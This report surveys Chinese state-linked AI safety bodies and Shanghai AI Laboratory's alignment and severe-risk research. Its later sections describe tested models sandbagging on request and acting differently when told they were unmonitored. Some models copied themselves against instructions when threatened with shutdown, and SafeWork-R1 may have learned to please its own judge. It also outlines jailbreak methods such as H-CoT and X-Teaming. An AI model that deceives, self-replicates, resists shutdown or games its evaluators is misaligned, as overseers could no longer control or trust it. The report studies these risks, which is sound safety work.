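# China's state-linked AI safety research institutions and their resources

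## What makes an AI safety institution state-linked in China

China has no single government agency for AI safety research. Government-backed laboratories, research groups at public universities, a think tank under the industry ministry, a national standards committee and a few private companies share the work. By contrast, the United Kingdom and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in late 2023, a national body that tests advanced AI and researches its risks. China launched its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025. Its Chinese name, which ends in the words for "research network" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), describes it more accurately.

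Frontier AI safety is research on severe harms that the most capable general-purpose AI could cause or enable, such as someone using a system to make a biological weapon or people losing control of the system itself. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Much alignment work only makes chatbots follow instructions better and has little to do with catastrophe, but a capable model that hid goals of its own would be both an alignment failure and a severe risk.

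An institution is state-linked if a ministry, a local government or a public university founded it, funds it, supervises it or supplies its staff. This broad definition covers both a professor's group at Peking University and a research institute of the police ministry, which are unlikely to have the same freedom to choose what they study.

### The kinds of body

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a ministry think tank, is the closest of these institutions to the government. It is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. CAICT writes policy reports and tests AI models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the year 2024 by a private Beijing group, calls CAICT "a non-state public institution"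 under the ministry. The phrase seems to describe a body that has its own legal status but still answers to the ministry.

Some laboratories are new-type research institutions, a Chinese legal form for research bodies that have state backing but freer hiring and spending rules than a government institute. *Counterparts* names two government-backed laboratories, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), as promising partners for foreign safety institutes. Both also develop AI. The survey, which predates CnAISDA, found that the Shanghai laboratory's main aim was to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs. Safety was not its stated focus, although it had already published widely relevant safety tests.

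Some university groups are technical laboratories, usually one or two professors and their students, that publish papers on how models behave. Others study policy, such as Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, which brings Chinese and foreign experts together. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, instead produces documents setting out what developers should test for and how.

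DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* calls CnAISDA a consortium of existing research institutions and finds no clear sign that it was a formal government office. Tsinghua University was the consortium's main point of contact.

### Four ties to the state

An institution's link to the state is easiest to see when a government founded it. In July and September 2024, the local governments of Shanghai and Beijing each established a laboratory for AI safety and governance. But government founding is weak evidence that an institution will be active. In its review, Concordia AI had seen no news of any activity by the Shanghai laboratory since its launch.

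Money is harder to trace because many budgets are not public, but it is clearer that there is little outside the state system. Nick Corvino argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent safety researchers have few career options because philanthropy is scarce and established full-time jobs are in short supply. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports his argument and adds the legal background. A foreign nonprofit must either register an office in China or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary activity must pass through the partner's bank account. Since 2023, the Charity Law has also stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party.

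The host of the US podcast The Cognitive Revolution reached a similar view after two weeks in China in July 2026. *Nathan Goes to China* (2026) contrasts the American safety field, which grew out of small nonprofits with a wealthy patron, with a Chinese field made up of professors on ordinary academic careers. The jobs are at public universities, so a researcher's state link is often weak evidence of their politics or of a ministry's plans.

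Supervision makes an institution state-linked only if the institution itself answers to a public body. Anyone in China who offers a chatbot to the public must register it with the government. According to Concordia AI, regulators get access to the model before launch, and both provincial and national offices must approve it. By the end of 2024, 302 systems had registered. If this process counted as supervision, every large Chinese AI company would be a state-linked institution and the term would be useless. DigiChina draws a similar distinction within CnAISDA, where some members sit under ministries while all are subject to some form of state supervision.

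Personnel ties connect all these bodies. For example, *AI Safety in China #26* (2026), an issue of Concordia's newsletter, lists the leaders of TC260's working group on AI safety. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT), a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. The head of a laboratory that builds models therefore leads the drafting of safety standards for models, alongside officials who usually work on policing and network defence. At the group's first meeting, on March 31, Zhou called on it to anticipate frontier risks.

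### What anquan covers

That mix of people makes more sense in Chinese, where the word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. It covers accidents, cyberattacks and political stability, so a reader can't tell from a title such as "AI *anquan* framework" which of these the document is about. Concordia translates the word as "safety/security" where the sense is unclear. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, does the same in the title of a CAICT report in *ChinAI #343*.

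In February 2024, for example, TC260 published a technical document on how to assess generative AI services. Most of it concerns domestic matters such as content that violates "core socialist values" (the Party's official list of national virtues), discrimination and commercial violations. Concordia AI adds in a footnote that the document also refers to long-term risks, including AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves, which are standard concerns in research on loss of control.

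Political risks get more weight than long-term ones. *Counterparts* reports that the passage on long-term risks was in an initial draft of the document, and that the first draft of the national standard based on that document left such risks out. According to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and information control, the national standards that followed in March 2025 list 31 main risks, with violations of core socialist values at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. One set of sample questions, which a body involved in the drafting helped to write, treats the promotion of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

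Colville was arguing against a belief that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, for example, had suggested that the vague official term was beginning to include international concerns about existential risk. Colville's evidence is strong on what a company must do to launch a product, but it does less to refute Sheehan's point that the term was widening. In September 2024 TC260 published a separate AI Safety Governance Framework that discusses biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control. A third version followed in September 2026, according to the contents page of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) cites a July 2026 study that found political requirements increasingly embedded in the technical standards for generative AI. *Anquan* has thus expanded on both sides, technical safety and political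 control. An institution's budget, test or staff list labelled "AI safety" may therefore be mostly about content control, and the only way to find out is to check the individual items.

### How large the field is

Concordia AI has counted Chinese frontier safety papers since 2023, and its count is the most widely cited of those done regularly. *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024) describes the method. Staff collected papers and preprints (papers posted before peer review) to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. They kept only work on frontier models, meaning large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research. They excluded autonomous weapons and security topics such as the theft of model weights. They then sorted the papers into alignment, robustness (resistance to attack), evaluations, interpretability (explaining what goes on inside a model) and wider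 "systemic" problems such as scientific misuse.

The most recent edition, by Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse, appeared on July 14, 2026 and covers July 2025 to June 2026. The last two rows below give its figures as EconoTimes reports them.

| Period | Papers a month | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months to autumn 2023 | 6 | Average | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
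| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 | Average | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
| 2024, to mid-December | 18 | Average | Concordia AI |
| June 2025 | Around 36 | Single month | EconoTimes |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month | EconoTimes |

These numbers are only roughly comparable. The early ones are averages over half a year or more, the later ones are single months, and researchers tend to post papers in bursts before conference deadlines. April 2026 was probably not an outlier, since The Cognitive Revolution reported 50 to 60 papers a month by the middle of the year, but that range comes from Concordia's own database, so it is not an independent check. EconoTimes does not say how Concordia selected papers for the 2026 edition. Looser criteria would explain some of the growth, but they would have to be much looser to explain it all. Even without a third of April's papers, the remaining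 38 would be more than double the monthly average for 2024.

In its review of 2024, Concordia noted that output had held steady through the year and that interest might have levelled off. It still expected the momentum to last into 2025, and thought research might speed up if breakthroughs in fields such as AI agents drew more attention. By June 2025, monthly output was about twice the 2024 average.

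The 2026 edition also identifies 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and finds that Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten. The group figures deserve more caution than the paper counts. In 2024 a group qualified if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, where senior scientists are usually listed, on at least three frontier safety papers over the past year. An earlier list with a looser criterion had 13 groups. Under the stricter criterion, Concordia dropped five, merged two at Tsinghua and added four, which left 11. By December 2024 the number was 24, although monthly output had barely changed. Concordia suggested that more researchers were making safety their main subject. The list may also have grown because papers from earlier years still counted towards the three, which would lengthen it over time even at a steady rate of work.

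Not all of these groups are state-linked. The 2024 list included ByteDance's Responsible AI team and Microsoft Research Asia, and the number of private company laboratories on it rose from two to five by the end of that year.

A paper count leaves out most of what a government or a funder would want to know. EconoTimes points out that it doesn't measure money or full-time jobs. A minor contribution to a large international paper can count as much as a year's work by a whole laboratory, and "co-authored" doesn't show who led the work. Most standards and government test results never become papers, so CAICT and TC260 barely appear in the counts. Chinese AI research of every kind has expanded, and the counts don't show whether safety's share of it has risen or fallen. Concordia tried a proxy for quality in 2024 and found that eight of the 11 groups had a leading safety author with a major conference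 award or nomination, or a place among the most cited scientists in their field. It called such measures incomplete and lagging, and they mostly reflect earlier work on other subjects. Publication counts also can't show whether any developer changed a model because of a paper.

### Concordia AI as source and participant

Much of what English-language readers know about this field comes directly or indirectly from Concordia AI. The paper counts in EconoTimes and on The Cognitive Revolution are Concordia's, and its 2024 report lists briefings to more than a dozen organisations, including the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind. Several accounts that appear to agree may therefore all rely on Concordia.

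Concordia is a private social enterprise, as its staff member Kwan Yee Ng explains in *AI Policy in China*, but it has ties to state-linked bodies. Its founder, Brian Tse, advises the government-sponsored World AI Conference in Shanghai and is an expert member of China's AI industry alliance, in which CAICT has a leading role, according to the speaker notes for *AI Governance in Singapore*. Concordia also co-wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. It takes part in discussions abroad as well. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026.

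Concordia depends on access to Chinese institutions and on foreign interest in them, so it has some reason to present their work as serious. But it also publishes results unfavourable to China. Its public risk monitor, which scores 47 frontier models on capability and safety, places Chinese models behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic on safety. Its paper database is also open, so sceptics can recount the papers. Its judgements about the framework are harder to rely on, because Concordia would be reviewing its own work.

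## Shanghai AI Laboratory and its alignment research

Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes safety papers, but it mainly builds AI models. Gong Zheng, then Shanghai's acting mayor, unveiled it in July 2020 at the city's World AI Conference. The ceremony also included investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan, He Wei reported in China Daily (*Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*, 2020). The laboratory describes itself as a "national-level new-type research institute" in *About Shanghai AI Laboratory*, published by China University Jobs.

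labindex's *PJLab*, a page in an anonymous online directory, names the Shanghai Municipal Government as the founder, in partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University and the AI company SenseTime. The page gives the wrong name for the current director, so its list of partners needs confirmation, but the mayor's part in the launch supports what it says about the city. It is less clear which public body supervises the laboratory now. The city government is the likeliest candidate, and the words "national-level" hint at a role for the central government as well.

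Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of SenseTime, was the laboratory's first director and signed a research agreement with the Chinese University of Hong Kong on its behalf in January 2021. Zhou Bowen took over in 2024 after Tang's death, according to labindex's *Zhou Bowen (周伯文)*. Zhou's official Tsinghua University CV, *Bowen Zhou*, dates the appointment to April, while *Profile*, by the German China think tank MERICS, dates it to July. Zhou spent 14 years at IBM and four at the online retailer JD.com. He is also a Tsinghua professor and the founder of a start-up, Frontis.ai. MERICS describes him as a supporter of both artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human-level abilities) and strong safety guardrails. In his first speech as director at the World AI Conference, in 2024, he called for a larger share of AI investment to go to safety.

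Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab launches summer recruitment for global research talent* (2025) lists five research fields in which the laboratory was hiring: large models, robots and other embodied systems, trustworthy AI, AI for science, and computing systems and data. Safety falls under trustworthy AI. The laboratory's major release of early 2026 was Intern-S1-Pro, an open model for scientific problems. It has one trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many specialised sub-networks and uses only a few at a time. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026), Intern-S1-Pro has 512 experts and uses eight of them for a given problem.

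Figures for the laboratory's size are poor. Its listing on the job site Epicareer, *上海人工智能实验室*, gives 201 to 500 employees. But *SafeWork-R1* (2025), the report on the laboratory's best-known safety model, lists more than 90 contributors. Together, these figures would mean that between a fifth and almost half of the staff worked on that one model. More likely, the job site's figure is too low, or many contributors were students or had their main posts elsewhere.

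The Center for Safe and Trustworthy AI does the laboratory's safety work and also wrote its report on severe risks, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025). There seems to be no public staff figure for the center. Its boundaries are also unclear, because the laboratory has used at least two other names for safety groups, AI Safety Center and AI45Lab, which may refer to the same people. Lu Chaochao, the technical lead of SafeWork-R1, appears as "Lead of Safe AI" in SCAI's conference biography *Chaochao LU* (2025). AI45Lab says it aims to move the industry from "Make AI Safe" to "Make Safe AI", meaning from adding protections to a finished model to training safety into it from the start.

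### The AI-45° Law

The "45" in the group's name refers to a 45-degree line described by Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) in *Towards AI-45° Law*, a position paper with Zhou as its last author. They argue that an AI system's capability and safety should ideally improve at the same rate, which traces this line on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. They place current AI far below the line and call it "crippled AI" because its capability has outrun its safety.

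The lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety low, lies beyond a red line. Yang and colleagues take their red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings. AI crosses a red line if it copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, helps to develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives people. A yellow line gives an earlier warning.

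They propose moving a system up towards the diagonal with three layers of techniques, modelled on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". Pearl's rungs are noticing associations, predicting the effect of an intervention, and working out what would have happened otherwise.

- The approximate alignment layer fits a model to human values from data. Its methods include fine-tuning (further training) on approved answers, and machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data.
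- The intervenable layer lets people or other models inspect and correct the system. It includes training on human feedback, training against attacks, and interpretability research.
- The reflectable layer would have the system examine its own reasoning, consider what would have followed from a different choice, and revise its decision.

The parallel with Pearl is loose, because fine-tuning a model is as much an intervention as giving it feedback. Yang and colleagues also define five levels of trustworthiness, for perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. In late 2024, they placed most leading models at the first level and an early version of OpenAI's o1 at the second.

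The law would require little of a developer whose model's capability had outpaced its safety. Yang and colleagues allow "some flexibility" within a range that they don't specify. A model below the yellow line needs only basic tests, and one above it needs stricter assurance, but they neither tell the developer to pause nor set a deadline for safety to catch up. Their text describes the yellow line as a level of capability, while their graph draws it as a distance below the diagonal, so a very capable and equally safe model would be past the line in the text but far from it on the graph.

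Later versions are no stricter. *R²AI* (2025) tolerates temporary deviations but warns that staying below the line increases the risk of "catastrophic misalignment" and that rising above it may needlessly stall innovation. According to *Physical AI* (2026), neither side should outpace the other over the long term. A developer that is ahead can therefore always describe its gap as temporary. The law also treats too much caution as a fault, so it suits a laboratory that builds large models better than a call to slow down would.

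### Measuring the angle

A 45-degree slope means one unit of safety for each unit of capability, but Yang and colleagues give no units for either axis, so the angle depends only on how someone draws the graph. For example, stretching the safety axis to twice its length turns a 45-degree line into a 63-degree line.

In later work, the laboratory uses benchmark scores, in per cent, on both axes. The SafeWork-R1 report includes such a graph, with a point for each version of the model saved during training. The slope, however, depends on which benchmarks are used. According to the report's tables, training raised the model's average safety score by 25.8 points and its average general score by 7.7, giving an angle of about 73 degrees. On XSTest-Safe alone, which measures how often a model answers harmless requests, the safety gain was 8.0 points and the angle would be 46 degrees, almost exactly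 what the law prescribes. On SIUO, which tests harmless-looking text and images that together call for a careful answer, the gain was 52.3 points and the angle would be 82 degrees.

Percentages also stop at 100, so a model with a near-perfect safety score could keep gaining capability with little room for its safety score to rise. A safety score can also fall when someone invents a better attack, even though the model hasn't changed. The number 45 therefore doesn't measure anything. A weaker rule would still work. On a fixed set of tests, safety should rise without capability falling, or capability should rise without safety falling. Anyone can check this, and the check would show whether a developer's new model was more capable but easier to misuse.

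### Training SafeWork-R1

SafeWork-R1, released in July 2025, was the laboratory's first big attempt to put the law into practice. The team started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model that handles both text and images, and trained it mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives scores for them and shifts towards the kinds that score well. Three other AI models, which the team calls verifiers, supplied many of the scores.

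The safety verifier sorts answers into six classes: safe with a refusal, safe with a warning, safe without risk, unsafe, unnecessary refusal and illogical. Without the unnecessary refusal class, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. The value verifier, trained on more than 80,000 examples from over 70 kinds of moral situation, labels answers "good" or "bad". The knowledge verifier judges answers to science questions. To penalize lucky guesses, the team trained it to treat a correct answer as a bad one if the model that gave it was unsure.

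Training had four stages. In the first, the model learned from long worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, many of them produced by more capable models. The second stage, M³-RL, began with general ability alone and then trained safety, values and general ability together. The team chose this order because models tend to forget safety training when harder material follows it, and because a more capable model is better at recognising a risky request. The reward at this stage was a weighted sum:

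*total reward = w₁ × visual focus + w₂ × helpfulness + w₃ × format + w₄ × task*

The task term covers safety, values and factual accuracy, and the team gave the four terms similar weights so that none would dominate. They also added dangerous questions disguised with synonyms and reordered sentences to imitate jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training).

The third stage trained the model to reason more briefly. The team had noticed that reasoning models often write out sensitive material while thinking, even when the final answer is safe. For general questions, they sorted each batch of answers by length and gave the shorter half a small bonus and the longer half a small penalty.

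In the last stage, the model learned to search the web, read pages and state its confidence in its answers. Rewarding accuracy alone tends to make models overconfident, so the team added a reliability target of 0.9. The weight on reliability rose automatically when the model missed the target and fell when the model exceeded it. On four search benchmarks, the share of confident but wrong answers fell from 43% to 8% on average, and accuracy rose from 26% to 43%.

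### Results against the base model and rivals

The table gives the report's main scores in per cent. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Base model | SafeWork-R1 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench (unsafe requests with images) | 70.4 | 92.0 | 78.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 |
| MSSBench (safe and unsafe situations mixed) | 53.8 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 59.6 | 70.5 |
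| XSTest-Safe | 91.2 | 99.2 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 100.0 |
| SIUO | 38.2 | 90.5 | 92.9 | 62.8 | 76.7 |
| Average of these four | 63.4 | 89.2 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 81.6 |
| Average of two value benchmarks | 49.9 | 64.9 | 53.0 | 52.2 | 44.7 |
| Average of five general benchmarks | 61.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 | 72.6 | 84.2 |

SafeWork-R1 had the highest average score on safety and values, ahead of leading models from mid-2025 that are now several generations old. It was also more capable than its base model. It answered more of the harmless requests, so refusing more often does not explain the safety gain.

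The report's summary is more favorable than its tables. It gives an average safety improvement of 46.54%, which must be a relative figure for a different set of tests, since the four-test average rose by 25.8 points, or about 41%. The score on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, fell from 86.3% to 74.9%, yet the summary states that general capabilities did not suffer. The report calls this "no significant drop", which is hard to accept for a loss of more than 11 points.

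The jailbreak tests have a more serious problem, because the laboratory used its own safety verifier as the judge. The verifier had also supplied rewards during training, so SafeWork-R1 may have learned to satisfy that judge in particular. By the verifier's scoring, SafeWork-R1 gave harmless responses to 90% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, against 61% for the base model and 81% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team read some of the conversations and found that the verifier did not give high harm scores to answers that were in fact harmful, which they acknowledge as a limitation of the method.

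Two further studies didn't rely on benchmarks. In the first, 237 people talked with five models and rated them, and SafeWork-R1 scored about as well as the leading models. According to the report, SafeWork-R1 never deceived users, but this conclusion came from software that analyses wording and can't establish whether a statement is sincere.

The second was an interpretability study, mainly on a smaller version of the model. The team measured how much information the model's internal state carried about a safe reference answer at each step of its reasoning. The amount jumped at certain words, such as "remember", "avoid" and "legal", and safety training made such words more frequent at the jumps. The team treats this as a sign of an "intrinsic safety mindset". A simpler explanation is that the model learned to write warnings and its internal state reflects the warning it is about to write.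 In one of the report's examples, SafeWork-R1 answers a question about balance on a snowboard and adds a caution about snowboarding in cities. To distinguish between the two explanations, the team would need to suppress the internal signal and see whether the model became less safe.

### Behaviour outside the tests, and the models of 2026

A model can do well on every benchmark and still behave badly elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, states the general objection that safety methods based on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other goals. A model's benchmark results can also differ from its behaviour elsewhere without any deception, and the laboratory's next models are a clear example.

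The lab's Safin series is an attempt to build safety into the structure of the network. *Safin-1* (September 2026) describes a model that saves snapshots of its running memory as it reads and can look back at them later. The team added a permanent memory, the Safety State, and trained only that part, using harmful requests with safe answers and ordinary requests with helpful ones. At each word, the model can use this memory or not. The Safety State cut the average success rate of jailbreaks by 52.3% in the 35-billion-parameter version, with fewer needless refusals than a standard fine-tuning method. However, whoever runs the model can detach the Safety State, which removes its protection. The team calls the work an initial exploration.

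One month later, *Safin-1.5* (2026) tested both generations against a wider range of attacks. The first three columns show how often attacks succeeded, so lower is better. H-CoT inserts false reasoning into the model's chain of thought, and X-Teaming adapts the attack over a long conversation.

| Model | WildJailbreak (%) | H-CoT (%) | X-Teaming (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
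| Safin-1 | 2.1 | 82.0 | 64.8 | 88.4 |
| Safin-1.5 | 1.2 | 14.0 | 32.1 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.9 | 8.0 | 56.7 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 84.9 | 98.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.4 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.5 | 18.0 | 77.8 | 99.6 |

Safin-1 looks much safer than Claude Opus 5 on WildJailbreak, but it is by far the worst model in the table on H-CoT. The WildJailbreak scores alone would mislead a reader, and SafeWork-R1's benchmark scores could do the same.

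The laboratory responds by continuing to search for new attacks and retraining the model on those that succeed. A separate paper, *ReSI* (2026), short for recursive safety improvement, describes this loop. In each round, automated attackers collect prompts that defeat the current model, small trials compare ways of repairing it, and the best ones go on to full training. The team accepts an update only if safety improves and the model's performance at following instructions and answering harmless requests stays within a set tolerance of the starting model's. This rule does not use the 45-degree slope. It is close to the weaker version of the law, and is more useful because that version can be checked.

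H-CoT's success rate fell from 82% to 14%, but the team also used H-CoT examples when choosing between versions of the model, so X-Teaming is the fairer test. X-Teaming's success rate halved, to the lowest in the table, but about one attack in three still worked. Safin-1.5 also refused 13% of harmless requests, while the outside models refused hardly any, so some of its lead over them may come from a greater tendency to refuse requests of any kind. That tendency can't explain much of its improvement over Safin-1, which refused almost as many harmless requests.

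Another part of Safin-1.5 bears more directly on severe risks because it aims to remove dangerous knowledge instead of teaching the model to withhold it. The team added new experts to the network, steered hazardous material on biology and hacking into them during training, and deleted those experts from the public version. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology fell from 83% to 44%, where guessing would give 25%. The removal also lasted in an earlier version made this way, which scored 41% after further ordinary training, while a model treated with a standard unlearning method returned to 82%.

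That durability depends on the developer restoring the deleted experts before each round of training and removing them afterwards. When the team trained the public version directly, accuracy rose to 64%. Outsiders who downloaded such a model would also lack the deleted experts, and they might deliberately train it on hazardous material. The method therefore looks stronger for a model that stays on the developer's servers than for an open-weight one, which anyone can download and modify.

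Safin-1.5 can also produce machine-checkable proofs, but only for logic problems about whether a claim follows from given premises. The proofs don't establish that the model will behave safely. None of the Safin benchmarks tests whether a model hides its goals. The laboratory's closest work on that problem in 2026 is *DeepSight*, a set of software tools released in February. One part, DeepSafe, runs conventional safety tests. The other, DeepScan, examines how a model represents safety-related ideas internally and whether different safety aims conflict within its parameters. Outside researchers could use DeepSight to check whether a model that passes DeepSafe's tests also looks sound when DeepScan examines its internals.

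## Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and tests for severe risks

Besides its alignment research, which aims to make models behave well, Shanghai AI Laboratory measures how much damage a model could do if someone misused it or it escaped human control. This work is based on the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the laboratory and Concordia AI published with a first set of test results in July 2025, to coincide with the World AI Conference. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the tests as building on global best practice, though it is otherwise critical of how Chinese developers have kept their safety promises.

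### How the framework works

AI45Lab's project web page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, divides severe risks into four domains by the source of the threat. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders. Loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine human control, and includes a slow decline in oversight as well as active resistance. Accidents come from operators' mistakes or a model's misjudgement in critical infrastructure. Systemic risks arise when a widely used technology doesn't fit the institutions around it.

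The framework then analyses each risk by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability (E-T-C). The environment is where a model runs, including the tools and systems it can access. The threat source is whoever or whatever would cause the harm, and the enabling capability is the skill the model would need. For instance, a model that can write working attack code is less dangerous if only vetted customers can use it.

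This analysis leads to the red and yellow lines. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete scenario that could contribute to it. Chen and colleagues, who ran the July 2025 tests, use the lines to place models in zones:

- In the green zone, a developer can deploy the model routinely but should keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen its protections and control the deployment.
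- In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

The red zone is stricter than the AI-45° Law, which never requires a developer to stop. But whether a laboratory suspends development or only deployment matters a great deal for loss of control, because it could keep training a model it hasn't released, and a model capable of escaping might do so before release.

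### Self-replication, from analysis to zone

Self-replication means an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer as well as write text) sets up a working copy of itself without human supervision. In E-T-C terms, the environment could be a computer cluster where the agent runs a service and has permission to start new software. The threat source is the agent itself. It would need to be able to notice a problem, decide that more copies would solve it, and launch them. The red line would be copies spreading with nobody able to stop them. An agent making more copies than its job requires is a step toward that outcome, so it would belong at the yellow line.

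The July 2025 test recreated such a scenario, according to Liu, Yu, Zhang and colleagues' summary in version 1.5 of the report, which the laboratory published in February 2026. The team asked each agent to keep a busy service running and did not tell it to copy itself. They recorded whether the agent noticed the overload, planned to replicate and carried out the plan. Larger models in the same family were riskier, but some very capable models stayed fully within their limits while others of similar ability replicated without control. Some models replicated less when resources were scarce, but a threat of shutdown could make them start again, even when their instructions forbade it.

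The last step is to assign a zone. Chen and colleagues report self-replication and deception together, with most models in green and several reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, in yellow. The developer of a yellow model could still release it under tighter control, for example by removing its permission to start new copies. The yellow rating for reasoning models is odd, because the later summary describes them as replicating with more restraint than other models. The models in yellow may have been exceptions, or they may be there because of their deception results.

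### The July 2025 results

The team finished testing 18 models on July 10, 2025. Thirteen were open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, and five were closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The selection fell slightly short of the frontier at the time. It included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not the stronger Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the laboratory compared with SafeWork-R1 in the same month.

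| Risk area | What the tests measured | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking puzzles; carrying out an attack without help | All green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Finding errors in laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge, and refusal to share it | Possibly yellow for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people and of other models | Mostly yellow |
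| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; hiding ability in a test | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Behaving differently without monitoring | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself while running a service | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Committing fraud as a group of agents | None |

The team assigned no zone to collusion because it is a systemic risk, which their method of comparing a model's capability with its risk doesn't cover. The tests leave out accidents. Safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling among newer models.

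The biological and chemical result is the least settled, though this may be the gravest risk area. The tests measured what models knew and whether they would refuse to share it. Chen and colleagues write that they would need detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment to say more. In the framework's terms, they had measured the enabling capability but had not worked out who would use it or where. Version 1.5 contains no new biological or chemical tests.

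In the cyber tests, models quickly solved puzzles of low or medium difficulty but failed those that needed extended planning. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they rarely recovered from an error. In the persuasion tests, models talked with people about nine controversial topics and tried to move them towards a chosen position. More capable models were more persuasive, while weaker ones sometimes hardened a person's original view.

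The deception tests came in two parts. In the first, the team asked a model a neutral question to establish what it believed, pressured it to say something else, and then asked whether it had been honest. In the second, they gave models a general knowledge test and then told them to aim for a specific lower score. Deliberately underperforming like this is called sandbagging. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also better at sandbagging. The result shows that models can hide their ability when told to, but it doesn't show that they do so on their own initiative.

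The tests for "uncontrolled AI research and development" looked for deceptive alignment. The name is misleading because it suggests tests of whether AI can improve AI without human help. In the first experiment, the team sent models jailbreak prompts in a stage described as an evaluation and in another described as unmonitored deployment, then compared the answers. A few advanced reasoning models showed moderate signs of deception. In the second, models labeled the safety of their own outputs when the labels could affect how soon capability work continued, and none showed clear signs of deception. The green zone here therefore means that models mostly behaved the same way with and without monitoring, and is not evidence that they were incapable of speeding up AI research.

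### Where the lines fall

A model's zone depends on its test score and the threshold the team sets, and the threshold can matter more than the score. This is clearest in the deception results. According to version 1.5, about 83% of models gave in to pressure to be dishonest in the July tests, yet most models were in the green zone for deception. A stricter threshold would have put most of them in the yellow zone.

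If the red line stands for an unacceptable outcome, a test in a sealed environment can at most reproduce a scenario that leads towards it. Such a test seems unable to place a model in red without a further judgement about what would happen in the outside world, so the finding that no model crossed a red line is less reassuring than it sounds.

Chen and colleagues call their boundaries preliminary, and others in the field have the same trouble. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review, finds no stable scientific consensus in the field and notes that new safety practices often depart from established risk management. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed about whether red lines are useful, and even supporters found phrases such as "autonomous self-improvement" hard to measure.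 One of them said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract danger behind it. For example, the number of copies an agent starts is easy to count, but a high count in a test cluster does not show that nobody could shut the AI down.

In the same interviews, a former researcher at a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed limit is crude, but a developer can't easily argue its way past one. The framework would have that benefit only if the laboratory set numerical limits before seeing the results.

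### Cyberattacks and persuasion in version 1.5

Version 1.5 covers cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The team tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and several Chinese models, and finished on January 31, 2026. The 2025 overview table gave zones, but the new one does not, so it is hard to tell whether the newer models had moved from green to yellow.

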